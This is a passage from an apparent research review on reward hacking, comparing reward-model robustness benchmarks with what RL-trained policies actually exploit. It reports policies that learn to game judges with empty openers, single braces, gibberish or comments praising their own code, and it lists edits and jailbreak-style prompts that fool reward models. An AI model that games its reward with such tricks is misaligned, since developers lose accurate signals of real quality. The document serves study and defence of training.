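The judge's acceptance rates don't explain which phrase the policy ended up using. Averaged over the five test sets, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Solution" 82.4 percent of the time, its Chinese equivalent 80.4 percent and "Thought process:" 79.3 percent. Neither "Solution" nor its Chinese equivalent appears among the 13 phrases listed for the failed run. The policy probably wrote them on their own too rarely for training to reinforce them. The comparison is rough because the run used different questions and capitalized "Process".

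The final outputs may not show which exploit appeared first, either. In two runs by Lyu and colleagues, the judge was Qwen2.5-7B and the starting policy had learned to occasionally write a single brace or "Thought process:". The policy exploited the brace first in both runs. "Thought process:", which the judge accepted more often, began to spread 10 steps later in one run and 130 steps later in the other, and it had replaced the brace by the end of both. The 94 percent in the failed run could likewise have resulted from competition among several openers.

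### How often training might find them

One collapsed run can't show how often such collapses happen. Zhao and colleagues plot the failed run beside one that did not collapse, but they don't say how many runs they made or how the two runs' settings differed. They also investigated this run because it had failed. Even if it had been their only run, its failure would be consistent with a true failure rate as low as 2.5 percent, the lower end of an exact 95 percent confidence interval.

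The ten-key test measures how often a judge accepts a phrase, so it doesn't show how often a policy writes one. Lyu and colleagues measured this for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters and found that 19 of its 174,760 responses fell into any of 14 known families of empty or manipulative answers. In four runs where the researchers had not first taught the policy to write such answers, it exploited none of these families within 300 training steps.

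At that rate, 120,000 responses would include about 13 such answers. In the main runs where Lyu and colleagues taught the patterns beforehand, a family had between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before it counted as exploited. The policy in the failed run therefore probably wrote empty openers more often at the start, or needed fewer rewards to learn the habit. Either is plausible, because it was a larger model, had no instruction tuning and was trained with a different algorithm. Measuring how often Qwen2.5-7B, before training, stops after an opener would help to distinguish these explanations.

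Ordinary training has also found other empty answers. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using a rule-based checker and a language model that reviewed the answers the checker rejected. When the reviewer was a 1.5-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned, its rewards diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts after about 450 iterations. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as a brace, or with long stretches of gibberish, and the reviewer accepted these answers. The researchers saw no reward hacking in runs with the untuned version of the same reviewer or with another verifier, xVerify-3B.

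A sudden drop in response length is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't identify an exploit. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the average length of one small policy's responses to medical questions fell from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49. The study did not test specifically for reward hacking, so it is unclear whether the verifier rewarded these responses or the policy broke down. On legal and financial questions, responses instead grew until many reached the length limit.

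## What robustness benchmarks measure and whether they predict training outcomes

A full training run for every candidate reward model is impractical, so developers usually compare reward models on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of responses, and the score is how often the reward model ranks them correctly. The score predicts fairly well how a reward model will do at picking the best of a few ordinary answers, but it is much less reliable for predicting what a policy will write after hundreds of updates against that reward model.

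### Accuracy on fixed comparisons

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. For example, for the prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean", the preferred answer is "Dolphin and shark" and the rejected answer lists three animals. The reward model scores each answer separately, and its accuracy is the share of prompts for which it scores the preferred answer higher. Guessing would give 50 percent.

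By early 2025, top reward models scored 95 percent or more on the original RewardBench, which left little room to tell them apart. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by giving each prompt one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 percent. In one type of item, the prompt includes a constraint, such as answering without the letter "u", and only one of the four responses obeys it. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. The best, with an average of 84.1 percent, was the same Skywork model that gave gibberish higher scores than GPT-5's answers.

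RewardBench 2 also has a few items with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well on these if every right answer outscores every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. This criterion is closer to what matters in training, because a policy trained on a reward model that strongly prefers "red" to "green" would learn to say "red" every time.

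RM-Bench, which Yantao Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether reward models can detect a small error regardless of an answer's style. Each item pairs a correct answer with one that contains a subtle mistake, and both come in a concise version, a detailed version and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. The metric is again accuracy. The hardest comparisons put a plain correct answer against a more elaborate wrong one, so a reward model that just prefers headings and bullet points would get them wrong.

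The two kinds of test can rank reward models differently. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that Skywork's 27-billion-parameter Gemma model scores 93.8 percent on RewardBench and 67.3 percent on RM-Bench, while Skywork's much smaller Llama model scores 92.5 and 70.1 percent.

Most items in these benchmarks are plausible answers, so a high score is little evidence of how a reward model will rate text that no ordinary model would write. Reward models with similar scores may also differ in ways that matter in training. Bukharin and colleagues' hardened reward model scored almost the same on RewardBench as the ordinary one, although it was much harder to overoptimize.

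### Edits that should not change the ranking

*reWordBench* applies 28 edits to RewardBench items that should leave the ranking of each item's two responses unchanged. Nine follow fixed templates, such as putting spaces around punctuation. Ten imitate natural noise, such as paraphrases, typos and errors from speech recognition. The other nine target code, mathematics or safety. The benchmark measures how many percentage points accuracy drops after an edit. The researchers tested three generative judges and seven reward models that output a score.

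The table gives example drops, each for one of the models the edit affected most. The last column is an inference about whether a policy could make the same change during training.

| Edit | Text changed | Accuracy before and after | Could a policy do this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments calling each line of correct code "bad" and each line of buggy code "good" | Response | 96% → 10% | Yes, by praising its own code |
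| Jailbreak instructions around a harmful request | Prompt | 91% → 8% | No |
| Buggy code added after correct code, and the reverse | Response | 93% → 15% | Only if it can also write the correct code |
| Request written in a simple letter-shift cipher | Prompt | 92% → 19% | No |
| Letters replaced with look-alikes from other alphabets | Both | 90% → 51% | In principle, but it would rarely sample them |
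| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | Response | 95% → 73% | Yes, easily |
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the text | Both | 79% → 77% | Yes, though it is unlikely to |

The swapped formats reveal a flaw in RewardBench itself. In its mathematics items, every preferred solution puts the final answer in a LaTeX box and every rejected solution puts it under an "Answer" heading, so a reward model can get many items right from the layout alone. Everyday edits also reduced accuracy. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of a newer version of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model from 83 to 68 percent. Eighteen of the 28 edits changed which of the seven scoring models was most accurate.

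Some of the most dramatic failures are weak evidence about policy training. Eight of the 28 edits change only the prompt, which the policy doesn't write. A judge that prefers harmful answers under a jailbreak prompt is a problem if users' prompts contain jailbreaks, but the policy can't cause that failure. The comments in code are more worrying, because a coding model writes comments all the time. But the test doesn't separate how much "good" raises a score from how much "bad" lowers it, and a policy would use only the first effect. Adding "bad" to both programs lowered the same model's accuracy only from 96 to 90 percent.

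The accuracy drop can also be zero when a reward model has an exploitable flaw. Most edits apply to both responses in a pair, so a change that raises both scores equally cancels out. Suppose a correct answer scores 6 and a wrong one 4, and that bold headings add 5 points to anything. With headings on both, the scores are 11 and 9, so the ranking is unchanged and the measured drop is zero. In training, however, a wrong answer with headings would score 9, beating a correct answer without them at 6. The policy would learn to add headings whether or not it learned to be correct. The researchers found that some edits with little effect on accuracy changed the scores drastically, and they warn that this could destabilize RL.

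Their repair acts on the scores directly. They paraphrased each response $y$ in the training data to get $\tilde{y}$, and trained the reward model to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R(x,y) - s)^2 + \alpha\,(R(x,y) - R(x,\tilde{y}))^2\right]$$

where $s$ is the score that annotators gave the response. The second term penalizes any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase, with a weight $\alpha$ of 10. The table compares the repaired model with one trained in the standard way.

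| RewardBench category | Original items, standard | Original items, repaired | Edited items, standard | Edited items, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat, hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The repaired model did worse on the original items in every category and better on the edited ones in every category except safety. Adding the paraphrases as extra training data helped less. The repair also helped with edits unlike paraphrasing, reducing the average drop they caused on chat items from 15.9 to 8.3 points. Training on mismatched responses had a similarly general effect.

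To see whether the repair improved a policy's answers, the researchers sampled 64 responses per prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. They also fine-tuned a model on responses selected this way. A language model judge preferred the repaired reward model's choices to the standard one's in up to 59 percent of comparisons. The researchers didn't train a policy against the score with RL, so the result supports using the repair to select answers but doesn't show that it would withstand longer optimization.

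### Choosing among answers and training a policy

RewardBench 2 scores also correlate best with how well reward models select answers. Malik and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt from one model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, and used each of 113 reward models to pick the highest-scoring response. They measured the quality of the selected responses on seven test sets covering mathematics, coding, factual questions and other skills. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their selections, which accounts for about three-quarters of the variation ($0.87^2 \approx 0.76$).

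Then they trained the same starting model with PPO on 17 of the reward models, with a KL coefficient of 0.05. The benchmark identified some of the worst reward models, but higher scores above about 50 percent made little difference to the trained policy. Reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 percent all produced policies of similar quality, close to the 60.3 points that the same model reached with DPO. The starting model scored 54.1 points.

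It mattered more whether the reward model and the policy started from the same model. When they didn't, performance fell significantly, and some of the top reward models on the benchmark failed to improve the policy. This happened even though both starting models came from Llama 3.1 8B. It also happened with a lower KL coefficient of 0.0325, and other benchmarks showed the same gap between selection and training. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to reuse the recipe of a high-scoring reward model with their own starting model rather than download the reward model itself.

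These runs cover many reward models but provide limited evidence about exploits. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate version of the policy across several settings. That makes sense if the goal is a good policy, but it leaves out most of the evidence of overoptimization, which appears later in training. Two reward models could look equal in this comparison even if training against one led to gibberish soon afterward and training against the other stayed safe for thousands of steps.

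Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared selection and training in a more controlled setting. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and randomly reversed a different share of the preference labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they calculated

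$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

where $J$ is the average gold score, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimized for the substitute and $\pi^*$ the policy optimized for the gold standard itself. If the starting policy scores 2, the gold-optimized policy 6 and the other policy 5, the ratio is 0.75. It is negative if optimization made the policy worse.

The researchers measured each substitute's accuracy on RewardBench prompts, using the gold standard to decide which response was better. Accuracy had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio when policies used best-of-$n$ sampling, and 0.61 when they trained with PPO without a KL penalty. The Pearson correlations were 0.75 and 0.64, so accuracy accounted for about 57 percent of the variation in the ratio with best-of-$n$ sampling and 41 percent with PPO. The 90 pairs reuse ten reward models, so they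 provide much less evidence than 90 independent pairs would.

The limited search in best-of-$n$ selection could explain much of the gap between selection and training. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling from the original model is about $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 nats for 16 responses and 3.2 nats for 64. If one response in 10,000 contains an exploit, a set of 16 has about a 0.16 percent chance of including one. A training run that samples 256,000 responses would draw about 26 exploits and could reinforce each one. Selection therefore mostly tests how a reward model ranks common responses, as benchmarks do.

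### Random errors and systematic ones

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply if a reward model's errors were pure noise. Suppose that the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma$. When a policy raises its score, the share of the gain that is real is

$$g = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}$$

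Accuracy on random pairs depends on the same quantity. Their integral for it simplifies to

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{g}$$

At 60 percent accuracy, about a tenth of any gain in score would be real. That share would rise to half at 75 percent and about nine-tenths at 90 percent. In this idealized case, developers could learn everything they need to know about a reward model from a benchmark, and more optimization would never lower true quality.

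Real reward models didn't follow the curve. Pairs of gold and substitute models with similar accuracy behaved very differently as best-of-$n$ optimization increased. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell, while with another it fell noticeably for nearly every substitute. Independent normal noise can't produce such a fall, so some of the errors must have been systematic, with substitutes giving high scores to responses that shared some fault. Accuracy counts systematic errors and random noise the same way, although a policy can learn to repeat only the systematic errors.

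Wen and colleagues found that using responses from the policy's own starting model did not consistently make a benchmark better at predicting training outcomes. For PPO, the correlation was 0.65 with the policy's own responses and 0.61 with RewardBench's original ones, a difference within the margin of error. For best-of-$n$, the correlation was lower with the policy's own responses, at 0.64 compared with 0.75. This is some evidence that matching the policy's outputs is not enough to make a benchmark predictive. But two ordinary responses per prompt would rarely include an exploit that initially appears in one in 10,000 responses, and randomly reversed labels are less likely than real preference data to create a consistent bias toward, for example, long answers.

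The quality of the responses mattered more than which model wrote them. For PPO, the reward model's accuracy predicted the outcome best when the preferred responses were among the best available and the rejected ones were average. For best-of-$n$, the most useful comparisons were between average and poor responses. This is consistent with PPO moving the policy further than best-of-$n$ does, which requires the reward model to rank very good answers correctly. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation with PPO results slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67.

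### Other measures that researchers have tried

In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a test of whether a reward model's scores depend on the question. Each item has two similar prompts with different correct answers, such as one about the primary colors in subtractive color models and another about those in additive models. The reward model has to score the answer that matches the prompt above the other answer. Reward models based on LLaMA-7B got 53.6 percent right on average, barely above chance, while people got 82.8 percent.

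The researchers then trained one policy on a standard reward model and another on a model fine-tuned with examples of this kind. Both answered 500 Stack Exchange questions. Human raters found the second policy's answers more useful (57.8 against 50.9 percent) but about equally relevant and factual. Fine-tuning had raised the reward model's accuracy to 64.2 percent on the new test, but only from 75.6 to 76.6 percent on ordinary preference pairs. The new test therefore detected a difference that the ordinary one mostly missed. However, two policies are too few to calculate a correlation, and the fine-tuning may have improved the reward model in other ways.

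Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, wanted to predict what real users would prefer. They measured 12 metrics in 12 domains, covering human preferences and answers with verifiable correctness. They also ran a full RLHF experiment in which people on a crowdsourcing platform compared the resulting policies. This design is stronger than one that relies on a gold reward model, because people make the final judgments. It measures how much users like a policy but doesn't identify which exploits the policy learned.

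*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites research in which a pessimistic evaluation predicted policy performance better than an average did. That makes sense if optimization exploits a reward model's weakest areas, since a model with a high average can still be very bad in one area. The paper also cites several studies that attribute the weak link between benchmark scores and policy performance to limitations of the reward model, including a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues on evaluating reward models through overoptimization.

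Work from 2026 has mostly confirmed that accuracy alone predicts training outcomes poorly. *R-Align* (2026) trained policies on generative reward models, which write a rationale before they give a verdict. On three benchmarks, the accuracy of the verdicts had a Pearson correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policies' performance. On one of them, HelpSteer3, a score that also considered whether the rationale was sound had a correlation of 0.947. But the models' verdict accuracies on HelpSteer3 were all between 73 and 76 percent, and such a narrow range makes any correlation with accuracy hard to detect.

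*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) observes that some ranking errors do no harm in training, and a few even help. It proposes versions of accuracy that weight each error by its expected harm to policy gradient training. These usually correlated better with the trained model's performance across the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, but the correlation could still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models respect individual users' preferences, claims a significantly higher correlation than other benchmarks with both best-of-$n$ and PPO results. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), still describes the relationship between accuracy and policy performance as poorly understood.

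Most of these studies try to predict how good the trained policy will be. A benchmark that correlates highly with policy quality may still fail to predict which errors the policy will exploit.

### Equal success rates with unequal risks

A benchmark built from edits has to decide how much each edit counts. If it tests $m$ kinds of edit, and $s_j$ is 1 when edit $j$ fools the reward model and 0 when it doesn't, the usual summary is

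$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j$$

Every edit has the same weight because the benchmark's author included it once, so if the author adds four versions of a typo attack, typos count four times. *reWordBench* averages over items, which gives more weight to edits that apply to more of them, but that weighting also depends on a choice about the dataset. PRM-BiasBench, the set of fixed edits to mathematical solutions, has the same limitation.

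A policy gives very different weights to the same errors. If $p_j$ is the probability that one of its responses contains error $j$, and the run samples $N$ responses, the expected number of the reward model's errors that turn up at least once is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j\left[1 - (1 - p_j)^N\right]$$

This assumes that the policy keeps sampling as it did at the start.

Suppose we test two reward models with ten kinds of edit. Each model fails on two, so both have an attack success rate of 20 percent. The table assumes the earlier illustrative run of 256,000 samples. The last column gives the score advantage at which a failure would make up half of the optimal policy's output when $\beta$ is 0.05.

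| Reward model | What fools it | Probability under the starting policy | Expected appearances | Advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Look-alike letters from another alphabet | $10^{-12}$ | 0.0000003 | 1.38 |
| A | An unreadable 20-token suffix | $10^{-140}$ | effectively 0 | 16.1 |
| B | Comments that praise the policy's own code | $10^{-4}$ | 26 | 0.46 |
| B | A final sentence that repeats the answer in bold | $10^{-2}$ | 2,560 | 0.23 |

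The policy has about one chance in 4 million of ever sampling any of reward model A's failures, but it will almost certainly sample both of B's many times. If every failure is worth one extra point, the KL penalty would also keep A's failures rare even with unlimited search, but it would not keep either of B's rare. Although the two models have the same benchmark score, only B is likely to cause a problem in this run.

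The score can also mislead a developer who tries to improve it. Training reward model A to recognize look-alike letters would halve its attack success rate but not affect the run. A third reward model that failed only on the bold sentence would score 10 percent, half of A's original rate, but would still be much more likely than A to be exploited.

The starting probabilities are only a first approximation, because training can reach some rare failures through partial rewards and behaviors that spread from one prompt to another. They are still a better guide than weighting every edit equally.

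### What a more predictive test would report

A test designed to predict exploits would report the log-probability of each successful attack under the policy the developer plans to train. Researchers can compute this with one forward pass through the policy if the attack works only as an exact string. For a family of attacks, such as praising one's own code, they would sample the policy many times and count how often the behavior appears.

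The test would also record what the attacker could change and list prompt edits separately. An attack that must keep the original answer can miss exploits that depend on omitting it, as the token search on Qwen's process reward model did.

To predict training outcomes, researchers would measure how much higher an exploit scores than the policy's best answers to the same prompt, since an exploit has to beat those answers in training. Benchmarks usually compare an attacked response with its paired response or with an average answer. Researchers would also report the spread of ordinary scores and the value of $\beta$.

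Researchers would then use short RL runs to check whether the predictions hold. They would train the policy on the reward model's score alone, save its outputs at regular intervals and judge them by some other measure. They would report both the best policy and the final one, since exploits often appear after the best point in training. They would also sort the flawed outputs into families and compare these with the families the attacks had found.

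A single run isn't enough to show whether training will find an exploit, because whether a policy ever samples a rare one can depend on chance. A few runs with different seeds can reveal a common failure but can't rule out an occasional one. If none of three runs finds an exploit, the true share of runs that would find one could still be as high as 63 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The upper limit falls to 45 percent after five clean runs and 26 percent after ten. Researchers would need 59 clean runs to show, at the same confidence level, that fewer than one run in 20 would find an exploit.

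These runs take a lot of compute. Frick and colleagues built their benchmark because they thought running a full RLHF pipeline for every reward model would take too many resources. Bukharin and colleagues needed 192 GPU-hours to train one policy. At that rate, five runs for each of ten reward models would take 9,600 GPU-hours, while RewardBench requires scoring only about 6,000 responses per reward model. Shorter runs would use less compute but would miss exploits that emerge late.

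A more basic objection is that the results would depend on the policy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that evaluating a reward model through a trained policy ties the result to an expensive and noisy process, and that nobody knows how much the result depends on choices such as the RL algorithm, the policy's architecture and the amount of computation. Malik and colleagues' experiments support this objection, since the same reward model could help one policy and fail to help another with a slightly different origin. A result from one small policy might not apply to the larger one that a developer plans to train.

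This is a good reason not to publish the outcome of one run as a general robustness score. It is a weaker reason to prefer a benchmark that leaves the policy out, because which exploits are reachable depends on the policy, and such a benchmark can't measure that. A practical compromise would be to run the same test on several policies of different sizes and families. Failures that appear with all of them would probably matter to most developers, and the rest would show how much the results depend on the choice of policy.

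*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* also points out that human approval usually provides both the reward model's training data and the final judgment of the policy. Both can therefore make the same mistake, such as favoring persuasive wrong answers, and testing more policies wouldn't solve this. Short RL runs can detect such exploits only if the final check uses something other than human approval, such as known correct answers or experts with enough time to verify each claim.
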